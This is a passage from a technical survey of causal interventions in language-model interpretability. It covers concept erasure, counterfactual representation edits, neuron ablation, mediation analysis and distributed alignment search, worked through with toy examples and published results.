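All three methods nearly eliminate the influence of stereotypes (a value of 1 means none), and SPLICE keeps more of the factual signal. In Llama 2 7B, however, that signal becomes 50% stronger than in the original model. This may be welcome in a fairer system, but a test of what the original model used should change only the property being removed.

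The toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose we use SPLICE to erase z while preserving the state's covariance with w. The first entry, z, covaries with w only because z and w are correlated. To keep that covariance without z, SPLICE has to write w into the entry, and the state becomes (0.94v, 0.94v, 1.56v). Readers 1 and 2 now output w and are right 80% of the time, so they seem to depend on z much less than they do. The mean squared change is 3.69, more than deleting the whole state would cause. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE prioritizes preserving the task covariance over keeping the edit small, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers.

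The closer two features lie, the more a linear edit must distort the representation to delete one and leave the other unchanged. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) proves that if their directions have cosine ρ, the edit must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and about 7 for ρ = 0.99. If the directions are parallel, no such edit exists.

### Nonlinear erasure

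None of these methods would alter the state (r, rz) from an earlier section, where r is a random sign. Both classes have a mean of zero, so LEACE leaves every vector unchanged, and multiplying the two entries still gives z.

*Kernel methods* address this by adding nonlinear features before erasing. If we extend the state to (r, rz, r · rz), the third entry is z, and a linear eraser can delete it. But a probe that is nonlinear in the extended space can still recover z by multiplying the first two entries. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) raises this objection against the kernel versions of R-LACE and spectral removal, which guard only against linear probes in one feature space.

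Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only if the new vectors and the property are statistically independent. They tested it by training several nonlinear classifiers on the new vectors and reporting the best result. On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the main task, the best classifier scored 12 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier method, depending on the dataset, and close to chance after Obliviator. This is good evidence that the classifiers they tried can recover little of the property, but it doesn't prove that no other classifier could recover more.

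Complete erasure has a price that no method can avoid. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound for the case where there are finitely many vectors and each occurs with only one value of the property. If the erased vector h′ carries no information about Z, then

I(h′; h) ≤ H(h | Z)

so what survives is at most the uncertainty about h that remains once Z is known. The toy model's state contains 1.72 bits, of which at most 0.72 can survive the perfect erasure of z. Since w alone accounts for 1 bit, no perfect eraser can keep w intact. LEACE seemed to manage it only because a nonlinear probe could still recover z.

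Amnesic probing faces a further obstacle because the edited vector must work as input to the rest of the frozen network. Obliviator's encoders produce new features, and *MANCE* (2026) points out that their number can differ from the original vector's. MANCE restricts other methods' edits so that the vectors stay close to those the network naturally produces. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) instead trains a decoder to rebuild the vector, but its guarantee of perfect erasure requires exact reconstruction and complete independence, which training on finite data may not achieve. Belrose and colleagues doubt that anyone can erase a property so that no nonlinear probe recovers it without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. They note that, in the worst case, a vector could contain the property in encrypted form, where no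 practical probe would find it even before erasure.

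## Changing a property instead of removing it

If a network uses grammatical number, erasing it should only cause more agreement errors. Accuracy should fall to about 50% if singular and plural subjects are equally common in the test. General damage to the vectors can have the same effect, which is why amnesic probing needs controls. If we instead edit the vector for "keys" to encode the singular, a network that uses number should produce "the keys is", and accuracy should fall towards 0%. Damage alone is unlikely to cause that, because a network has to process a sentence fairly well to choose the wrong verb form every time.

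A *counterfactual representation* is a vector edited to encode a different value of a property, rather than no value. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) interpret accuracy near 50% as a sign that the edit has erased subject number, and accuracy near 0% as a sign that it has reversed it. Researchers were running experiments that change a property before amnesic probing existed, and the first was an attempt to correct a network's mistakes.

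### A nudge after the subject

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (*Under the Hood*, 2018) studied a two-layer LSTM that predicts the next word. They tested it on 41 English sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and on 369 nonsense versions made by replacing the content words at random. The LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

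Probes suggested where the errors began. In sentences that the LSTM went on to get wrong, number was already harder to read at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore intervened at that point:

1. Train four probes to predict the verb's number, from the hidden state and the memory cell (a second vector that an LSTM carries from word to word) of each layer.
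2. Run the LSTM up to and including the subject, then pause it.
3. Compare each probe's prediction with the correct number, and compute the *gradient* of the error, which gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would increase the error fastest.
4. Move the vector against the gradient, with a step size of 0.5, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence.

For a logistic probe trained with log loss, the edit is

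h′ = h − 0.5 (p − y) u

where p is the probability the probe gives to "plural", y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and u is the probe's direction. If the subject is plural and p is 0.9, the vector moves by only 0.05u. If p is 0.2, it moves by 0.4u. The edit thus mainly affects sentences in which the probe is wrong or unsure.

Accuracy rose to 85.4% on the original sentences and to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. In one example, which begins "An official estimate issued in 2003", the LSTM slightly preferred "suggest" without the edit. The edit made "suggests" about twice as probable as "suggest" (if the published scores are natural logarithms) and hardly changed the scores of the words in between. Probes on later states also became more accurate, and for some of them the gain grew as the sentence went on, so the LSTM carried the correction forward.

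The experiment is good evidence that the probes found directions that influence the verb. But the researchers supplied the correct answer, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the LSTM could have corrected itself, or that the probes had information it lacked. The label they supplied is the verb's number, which the test also measures, so the edit may have pushed the LSTM towards a verb form without correcting its record of the subject. They report no nudges in random directions or towards the wrong number, either of which would have helped to separate these possibilities. The gain on the original sentences is only three out of 41, which makes it less reliable than the gain on the nonsense sentences, about 18 out of 369.

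### Two readings of the same sentence

An ambiguous sentence has two correct readings, so an experimenter can push a network towards either one without making the sentence ungrammatical. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", with one word masked. If the woman saw the boy, and the dog was falling, the word is "was". If she saw that both were falling, it is "were".

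They edited BERT's vectors with probes for syntactic structure, of two kinds that Hewitt and Manning had designed. A *depth probe* predicts how far down each word sits in the sentence's parse tree, and a *distance probe* predicts how many links in the tree separate two words. For each reading, they wrote down the parse tree and changed the vectors by gradient descent until the probe's predictions stopped getting closer to it. Each step has the form

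h ← h − η ∇L(f(h), s)

where f is the probe, s the desired parse, L the loss and η the step size. Giulianelli and colleagues took one step of this kind, whereas this procedure continued until 5,000 steps in a row had brought no improvement. It also works with nonlinear probes, since it only needs a gradient.

Edits made with a three-layer distance probe changed the 24-layer BERT's predictions in the direction expected from grammar. At every layer from 4 to 21, the model gave "were" and other plural candidates more probability when its vectors were edited towards the plural reading than when they were edited towards the singular one. In a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet … ran", edits towards one reading favoured adverbs like "suddenly" and edits towards the other favoured words like "she". Edits made with the depth probes had no consistent effect, although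 the probes predicted depth well. No probe had a consistent effect on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues suggested that this model might not use syntax, but said they couldn't prove it.

All three revised that suggestion a year later, with two new co-authors, in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022). They argue that a probe and a network may rely on different copies of the same information. If a vector holds two copies of a parse, and the probe learns to read only the second, gradient descent changes only the second. A network that reads the first copy then gives the same answer as before.

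They found signs of such copies by splitting each 768-number vector in half. In the question-answering model, they estimated that the first half carried 2.7 nats of information about word depth (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the second half 2.8, and the whole vector also 2.8. Either half therefore carried nearly all the information. To address this, they used a *dropout probe*, which loses a random share of its input entries in each round of training and so has to learn to use every copy. Edits made with dropout probes changed the question-answering model's answers in the predicted direction on all three sets of test sentences, though the effects were smaller on two of them. The dropout probes were worse at parsing than ordinary ones, so probe accuracy again failed to identify the more useful probe.

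The earlier null result was therefore at least partly a failure of the method. Training the probes for longer also helped. But when the entries that carry the property are missing, a dropout probe learns to use anything that correlates with the property, so an edit made with it will change those correlates too.

Supplying the correct parse also improved the model's answers to questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" On two models trained for natural language inference, the edits had no measurable effect. Tucker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these models may not use syntax. However, the tests were poorly suited to detecting an effect. Both models answered "follows" to every ambiguous prompt, and on the other test one of them was already 99% accurate, so a correct parse could hardly have improved its score.

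### AlterRep: inside or outside the relative clause

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) adapted INLP to change a property instead of deleting it. The paper tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it predicts a verb. In "The skater the officers love … happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it must agree with "skater". A model that treated the verb as part of the clause would make it agree with "officers".

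Their method, AlterRep, starts from the directions w₁, …, wₘ that INLP finds, here for telling words inside a relative clause from words outside one. Let each direction have length one, and let h_N be what remains of h when all of them are projected out. Amnesic probing would pass h_N to the rest of the network. AlterRep puts the directions back, all with the same sign. Its formula simplifies to

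h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

where h⁺ encodes "inside", h⁻ encodes "outside", and α sets the strength. With α = 4, a component of −0.5 becomes +2 in h⁺ and −2 in h⁻. Because the directions are at right angles to one another, wᵢ·h⁺ equals α|wᵢ·h|, which can't be negative. Every INLP classifier whose boundary runs through the origin therefore classifies h⁺ as inside the clause and h⁻ as outside, wherever the word really was.

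Ravfogel and colleagues used only past-tense verbs in the training data. English past-tense verbs (apart from "was" and "were") don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to encode number itself. To prevent a classifier from succeeding by recognising the word, they took some of the words outside relative clauses from matched sentences that had no relative clause. For example, "book" is inside the clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

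They used eight directions and α = 4, edited only the masked verb's vector, at one layer at a time, and measured the *probability of error*: the wrong form's share of the total probability that BERT gives to "is" and "are". Before the edit it averaged 8% in sentences with an attractor. The results for the 12-layer BERT were:

| Test sentences | Edit | Expected change in error | Largest change found |
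|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause with an attractor | Inside (h⁺) | Up | +14 points, layer 7 |
| Relative clause with an attractor | Outside (h⁻) | Down | −2 points, layer 6 |
| The same, but only those BERT had got wrong | Outside (h⁻) | Down | −16 points, layer 6 |
| No attractor, or no relative clause | Either | None | No significant change |

The design avoids the main weakness of Giulianelli and colleagues' experiment, because the edit changes one property and the test measures another. An edit that only pushed BERT towards "are" would raise the error for some subjects and lower it for others, whether or not the sentence contained an attractor. Here the error rises only where mistaking the clause boundary would lead BERT to the wrong noun. Edits along ten random sets of directions produced small changes that didn't fit the predictions.

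The evidence that h⁻ helps is weaker. The 2-point drop is within the margin of error, as one might expect when BERT makes few mistakes to begin with. The 16-point drop is weaker evidence than the 14-point rise because it was measured only on sentences BERT had got wrong, where almost any disturbance could turn some wrong answers into right ones.

Edits using directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with another type, though less strongly. Ravfogel and colleagues infer that BERT represents relative clauses partly as a general category. Linear probes recognised words inside relative clauses with over 90% accuracy at every layer above the word vectors, but only edits at layers 5 to 8 had the expected effect. Amnesic probing showed a similar pattern for phrase boundaries. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that an edit without effect is harder to interpret, because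 the later layers are nonlinear and may transform the edited vector in unforeseen ways.

### Reversal in the toy model

In the toy model the state is (z, z, w), where w equals z on 80% of inputs. INLP finds the direction (1, 1, 0) first and (0, 0, 1) second. The table compares deleting and reversing the state's component along one or both directions, with the readers' accuracy in per cent. The last row is AlterRep with α = 1, which pushes the state towards the opposite of the true z.

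| Edit | State | Reader 1 (first entry) | Reader 2 (sum of first two) | Reader 3 (third entry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (z, z, w) | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Delete first direction | (0, 0, w) | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Reverse first direction | (−z, −z, w) | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Delete both | (0, 0, 0) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Reverse both | (−z, −z, −w) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| AlterRep on both | (−z, −z, −z) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

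Reversing the first direction flips every answer of the two readers that use z and does not change reader 3's answers. When the edit also includes the second direction, reader 3's answers change too, although it uses only w. AlterRep makes reader 3 wrong on every input because the edit pushes w to the same side as z. An error in the predicted direction is therefore good evidence that random damage did not cause it, but the cause could still be a correlated property that the edit changed along with the target.

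An experimenter can still distinguish the readers using the inputs where w and z disagree, which in the agreement example are the sentences with attractors. Reader 3 gets these inputs wrong before the edit. Since w is already on the side AlterRep targets, the edit leaves it there and reader 3's answer doesn't change, while readers 1 and 2 go from right to wrong. But the experimenter has to know about w to think of examining these inputs separately.

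Reversal works better than deletion when the experimenter has found only one of the two copies of z. Deleting the first entry doesn't affect reader 2, but reversing it gives (−z, z, w). Reader 2's sum is then zero, and its accuracy falls to 50%. With α = 4 the state is (−4z, z, w), the sum is −3z, and reader 2 is always wrong. A large α can thus override a copy that the probe missed. It can also take the vector outside the range the network normally encounters. At α = 6 and above, Ravfogel and colleagues saw some extra errors in their control sentences as well. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) examines how reliable such edits are, also using subject-verb agreement.

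### Reversing number itself

AlterRep raised the 12-layer BERT's probability of error by at most 14 points, far from a complete reversal. Hao and Linzen wanted to know whether a linear edit could determine the verb outright. They used INLP to find directions b₁, …, b_k for the number of the subject, and edited BERT's vectors with

h̃ = h − α Σ (h·bⱼ) bⱼ

With α = 1, this is the projection used in amnesic probing, and with α = 2 it is an exact mirror image. The researchers tried several settings and focused on α = 5 and k = 8, which had the largest effect. Setting α = 5 turns a component of 1 into −4.

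Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb in 91.7% of the test sentences. With the vectors of all words edited at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. With only the subject edited at that layer, it still chose the right verb in 57.5%, because in some sentences another word also reveals the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", for example, "admires" also shows that the author is singular, and editing the subject alone had no effect on sentences like this. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the subject reveals its number, and editing it at any layer up to 6 brought accuracy close to zero.

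At layers 10 to 12, directions learned from subjects had no effect, but directions learned from the verb's position lowered accuracy at layer 12 to 7.6%. This agrees with Lasri and colleagues' finding that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. The same edit along eight random directions multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, by 52.8. However, the two edits may differ in size, because each is proportional to the vector's components along the chosen directions.

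Hao and Linzen conclude that a linear encoding of number determines BERT's choice of verb, and that the smaller effects in earlier studies suggest the encodings changed there play only a minor part. The first conclusion fits their data well, at least for sentences built on one template. Their comparison with AlterRep is less fair, because AlterRep changed information about clause boundaries, which affects the verb only by determining which noun it agrees with, while Hao and Linzen changed number directly.

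The same contrast between removal and reversal appears in newer models. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found a single direction for grammatical number in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Removing it made agreement worse. Flipping it reversed the choice between singular and plural verbs, even in text the models generated freely, which is a form of steering. Schiffman's method looks for directions to which the scores of "is", "are", "was" and "were" are sensitive, so the effect on verbs is less informative than the finding that one direction was enough.

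Deleting a component sets it to zero, which is neutral between singular and plural only if zero lies between the values that encode them. Solinsky and Pakhomov's results suggest that Pythia-70M encodes plural as 1 and singular as 0. If so, deleting the component turns every plural into a singular, and flipping its sign leaves singulars unchanged.

All the probe-based edits assume that the probe's boundary lies near the one the network uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by not using a probe. To change "is" to "are", the method moves h to increase the score of "are" minus the score of "is". At the last layer, the direction is the output weights for "are" minus those for "is". This guarantees that the edit affects the output, but it also means that a changed verb is no longer evidence that the model uses number.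 The method would find a direction that favours "are" even if the model did not represent number.

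## Tests on neurons, paths and aligned subspaces

Most of the edits described so far use a probe to find the direction that encodes a property. If the probe finds a copy that the network ignores, or a correlated property, the edit targets the wrong direction. Other researchers instead edited the network's own units, or copied values from one run of the network into another.

### Switching off single units

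In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) tested every unit of an LSTM language model, which was small enough for this, with 1,300 units in two hidden layers. For each unit, they fixed its activation at zero, ran the network on constructed sentences, and counted how often it still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

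Two units stood out, 776 and 988. Switching off unit 776 reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and switching off unit 988 reduced it only when the subject was singular, so they were named the plural unit and the singular unit. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence begins | Intact | Plural unit off | Singular unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
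| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

No single unit was necessary when the verb directly followed its subject, because the network encodes number redundantly. Similarly, deleting one copy of z in the toy model leaves reader 2 unharmed. Lakretz and colleagues found that a linear classifier could also read number from the rest of the network, but its answers reversed after a second noun with the opposite number, because these other units encode the number of the most recent noun. Ten of them had output weights that favoured one verb form over the other, and switching off all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than switching off random sets of ten did.

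The network thus holds both the right cue and the misleading one at once. Linzen and colleagues had seen signs of this in their 50-unit network. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two number units almost always encoded the correct number, even when the network got the verb wrong, and suggested that the other units had interfered in those cases.

To find what controls how long the number units hold a value, they did use a kind of probe, a regression that predicted each word's depth in the parse tree. Unit 1150, which had a high weight in the regression, becomes more active between the subject and its verb, and its activity drops sharply afterwards. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest those units receive, and they act to preserve the stored value and block new input. When the researchers switched off all the units that the regression singled out, accuracy fell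 on most of the sentence types with an intervening noun. This is evidence that the group matters, but the evidence for unit 1150's specific role is mainly its activity and its weights.

Setting these units to zero partly changes the information they store instead of only removing it, as with the plural feature in Pythia. The singular unit takes a negative value after a singular subject and stores nothing after a plural one, so setting it to zero probably puts it close to its "plural" state.

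### How much of an effect passes through a component?

Instead of zero, one can give a neuron the value it would have had on a different sentence. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took this idea from the study of causes in medicine and elsewhere. A drug may give patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which also affects their health. Mediation analysis separates the effect that runs through the aspirin, the *mediator*, from the rest. In a language model, the change of input plays the part of the drug, and a neuron or an attention head plays the part of the aspirin. (A Transformer layer carries out attention through several such heads.)

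They studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of models that predict the next word. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 31.5/2.4, or 13.1. Each effect is the ratio after a change divided by the original ratio, minus one:

- **Total effect:** change the word and let everything follow. Here it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
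- **Natural direct effect:** change the word but hold the mediator at the value it had for "nurse".
- **Natural indirect effect:** keep "nurse" but give the mediator the value it would have for "man".

Suppose the word affects the ratio only through two neurons, and each multiplies the ratio by ten when it switches to its "man" value. The ratio is 0.1 for "nurse" and 10 for "man", so the total effect is 99. Switching only the first neuron gives a ratio of 1 and an indirect effect of 9. Changing the word while holding that neuron fixed also gives a ratio of 1, so the direct effect is 9. The indirect and direct effects add up to 18, which is far less than the total effect of 99.

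This matters for two of Vig and colleagues' conclusions. In the small GPT-2, the indirect effects of individual neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. They inferred that neurons act in synergy, but neurons that contribute independently to the scores of "he" and "she" would also produce such a gap, because their effects multiply the ratio, as in the example. For attention heads, which they tested on other sentences, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total, which surprised them because the model isn't linear. But the total effect in that test was only 0.25 in the same model, and small effects almost always nearly add up. For example, two factors of 1.1 multiply to 1.21, which is close to 1.2.

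The finding that few components produce the effect depends less on the scale. Changing ten of the small model's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and changing about 4% of its neurons was also enough. With random weights, the model's total effect on the sentences about professions was 0.12, compared with 112.28 for the trained model.

The total effect reflects the ordinary meaning of "man" as well as bias, so the neurons partly mediate that meaning too. A model that assigned equal probability to "he" and "she" after "nurse" would have a ratio of 1, and if "man" still gave 13.1, the total effect would be 12.1.

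In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same definitions to subject-verb agreement. They swapped the subject for its singular or plural counterpart and measured the ratio between the probabilities of the two verb forms. When the verb directly followed its subject, total effects in GPT-2 ranged from 1,000 to 5,000. The effects were larger when adverbs separated the subject from the verb, and smaller when the separating phrase contained another noun. Larger models did not consistently show larger effects, and models with random weights showed effects close to zero.

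Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effect of each neuron and averaged the largest 5% of effects in each layer. When subject and verb were adjacent, this average grew towards the top layers. When even one adverb separated them, it peaked at the word vectors and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. They infer that there are two mechanisms for agreement, one of which operates only when subject and verb are adjacent. In XLNet, a model trained on many different word orders, the pattern was the same for all sentences, so they infer a single mechanism.

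Part of this has a simpler explanation. Vig and colleagues edited neurons at the position of the word they had replaced. If Finlayson and colleagues did too, then when the verb directly follows the subject, GPT-2 predicts the verb from the edited position, so the top layers there must matter. When an adverb comes between them, GPT-2 predicts the verb from the adverb's position. Nothing can travel from the subject to the adverb after the last layer, so the effect at the top must be zero whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder position, so its effects would fade at the top with or without the adverb.

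### Swapping states between inputs

Mediation analysis measures how much a component contributes, but two components with equal effects may have different functions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to test a full hypothesis about what a network computes and where. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a location in the network. An *interchange intervention* then runs the network on a base input but replaces the state at one location with the state that a source input produces there. Making the same replacement in the algorithm gives the output predicted for the network.

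Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. Perhaps it first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the swap should replace 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the output should change from 6 to 12. A network that stores y + z at that location would also give 12, however, because 1 + 5 + 6 is 12 as well. A different source separates the two:

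| Content of the location | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |

This is why the definition requires agreement for every pair of inputs. If the network and the algorithm agree under all such interventions on all variables, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description that predicts both the network's ordinary outputs and the effects of interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind these definitions.

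Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried this on natural language inference, with sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". One can compute the answer step by step from the relations between matching words and phrases. A fine-tuned BERT got 88.5% of the test pairs right, and an LSTM got 46.3%. For each relation, such as the one between the two object phrases, they took 1,000 examples that the model answered correctly and performed all one million swaps. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted output.

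For almost every relation, the researchers found a substantial group of inputs for BERT and a much smaller one for the LSTM. BERT thus follows the step-by-step procedure on some inputs. This doesn't show that it does so in general, because the researchers selected each group after seeing how the swaps turned out.

They also trained probes at the same locations, and these could decode the relation between the object phrases almost everywhere. Subtracting the accuracy on a control task did not qualitatively change this result. But swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, most clearly in layer 4 at the position of an adjective. This is one of the most direct comparisons of what a network encodes with what it uses, because both tests cover the same model, property and locations.

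### Learning which subspace to swap

Swapping whole vectors is crude, because everything else in the vector comes along. Swapping single neurons assumes that each variable has neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example in which that assumption fails. A small network computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

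h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Take "false, true" as the base and "true, true" as the source. Replacing p should turn the answer into "true". But swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If we first rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p. Swapping that coordinate and undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network answers "true".

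*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the rotation. For a variable that occupies a single direction v of length one, the swap is

h′ = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·v) v

which replaces the component of the base along v with that of the source. DAS runs many swaps, compares each output with the one the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent while the network stays frozen. The share of swaps with the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The experimenter still has to choose how many dimensions each variable gets, though a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this too.

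In one test, networks had to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or different in both. The natural algorithm first determines whether the objects in each pair are equal. In the first hidden layer, DAS found subspaces for these two variables with an accuracy of up to 100%, whereas the best groups of neurons in a brute-force search reached 60%. A search for the first object's identity within the subspace for the left pair's equality had an accuracy near 50%, which is chance, so the subspace seems to contain the relation itself. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same swaps used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated.

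A second test led to a different conclusion. On pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", DAS found a subspace in layer 9 of BERT for whether one word entails the other, again with 100% accuracy. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split that subspace into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with an accuracy of 97 to 98%. The subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them, which a later layer could work out. A perfect score therefore shows that replacing the subspace has the same effect as replacing the variable, but not that the network has computed the variable by that point.

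### Pathways the network does not normally use

DAS searches for any direction that produces the predicted output, so it might find one that plays no part in the network's usual computation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen. The learned direction can combine a component that varies with the property but has no influence on the output with a dormant component, which would influence the output but hardly varies on real inputs.

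A state with three entries is enough to reproduce the problem. Let

h = (z, 0, z)

where z is +1 or −1, and let the network answer with the sign of h₃ + 2h₂. Normally the second entry is always zero, so only the third determines the answer. The table shows what happens when the base has z = +1 and the source has z = −1, so that a successful swap makes the score negative.

| Direction swapped | Edited state | Score |
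|---|---|---|
| First entry | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |

Swapping the first or second entry alone has no effect, but swapping along the direction that mixes them reverses the answer every time. The first entry supplies the difference between base and source, and the swap carries half of that difference into the second entry, which then overrides the third. This direction therefore scores as well on interchange accuracy as the third entry, the only one the network actually uses.

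A possible safeguard is to remove from the learned direction any part that the later layers ignore, then repeat the swap. In the example, this leaves only the second entry, and the effect disappears.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

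The "p and q" network shows how a test for illusions could reject a sound explanation. The network's output depends only on h₁ + h₂, so part of the correct direction for p has no influence on it. If we remove that part, only the direction of the sum remains, and swapping it replaces p and q together. With the base "true, false" and the source "true, true", the output would become "true", although replacing p with the same value should change nothing. The test would therefore reject the direction that DAS correctly finds.

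The reply is therefore a reason not to treat every direction with an ignored component as an illusion. The three-entry example is still a problem, because its mixed direction passes every interchange test and the explanation is still wrong. DAS selects directions for their effect on the output, so that effect can't be the only evidence that the network uses them.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

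DAS uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, including a nonlinear one learned by another neural network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network.

One assumption is that every input produces a different hidden state. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the state, calculate the value of every variable in the algorithm, and put each value in its own coordinates. Because the map carries out the algorithm, the network only has to be able to produce each answer from some state. After a swap, the inverse map returns a state from which the network gives the required answer.

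They confirmed this in experiments on the task with two pairs of objects and on one in which a language model must name the right person at the end of a sentence. Interchange accuracy was nearly perfect even in networks with random weights. The maps also worked on inputs they had not been trained on, so the usual check for overfitting, testing on held-out data, doesn't reveal the problem.

This closely resembles the earlier dispute over probe complexity, in which Pimentel and colleagues made the same assumption about inputs and vectors. An unrestricted alignment map can't distinguish a network that implements an algorithm from one that doesn't, just as an unrestricted probe can't distinguish a good encoder from a useless one. Intervening doesn't prevent this, even though the rest of the network does run, because the map determines the state from which it runs.

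The proposed remedies are similar too. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the network encodes the variables linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. The choice of maps then has to count as part of the hypothesis, as does the choice of probe family in probing.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already run DAS on random networks that performed at chance. It could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took this as reassurance that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. However, the rise in the large networks is a reason for caution, and for reporting an untrained network's score alongside the trained network's, as Zhang and Bowman did for probes.

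*MIB*, the "Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), provides a common test for methods of this kind. Participants must identify which features of a hidden vector correspond to a given variable, such as whether to carry the one in addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 31 + 42, which needs no carrying, replacing the right features of the base with those of the source should change the answer from 42 to 32. In the benchmark's own comparison, DAS did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than the plain entries of the vector. This is partly to be expected, because DAS is trained on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores and sparse autoencoders are not. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods later brought substantial improvements in a shared task based on the benchmark. Sutter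 and colleagues' result makes it worth testing how well the same methods score on a network with random weights.

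## When the result of an intervention can be trusted

Researchers usually conclude that a model uses property Z if its output changes after an intervention that alters Z, and that it doesn't use Z if the output stays the same. Both conclusions rest on premises that researchers can't confirm from the output alone.

A changed output shows that the model uses Z only if:

- the edit changed how the state encodes Z
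- the edit changed nothing else that affects the output
- the later layers still work normally on the edited state

An unchanged output shows that the model doesn't use Z only if:

- the edit reached every copy of Z that the later layers might read
- no later layer rebuilt Z from other information
- the test was sensitive enough to detect a change

Correlated properties, redundant copies, abnormal states and the sheer size of the vectors each threaten some of these premises.

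### Correlated properties

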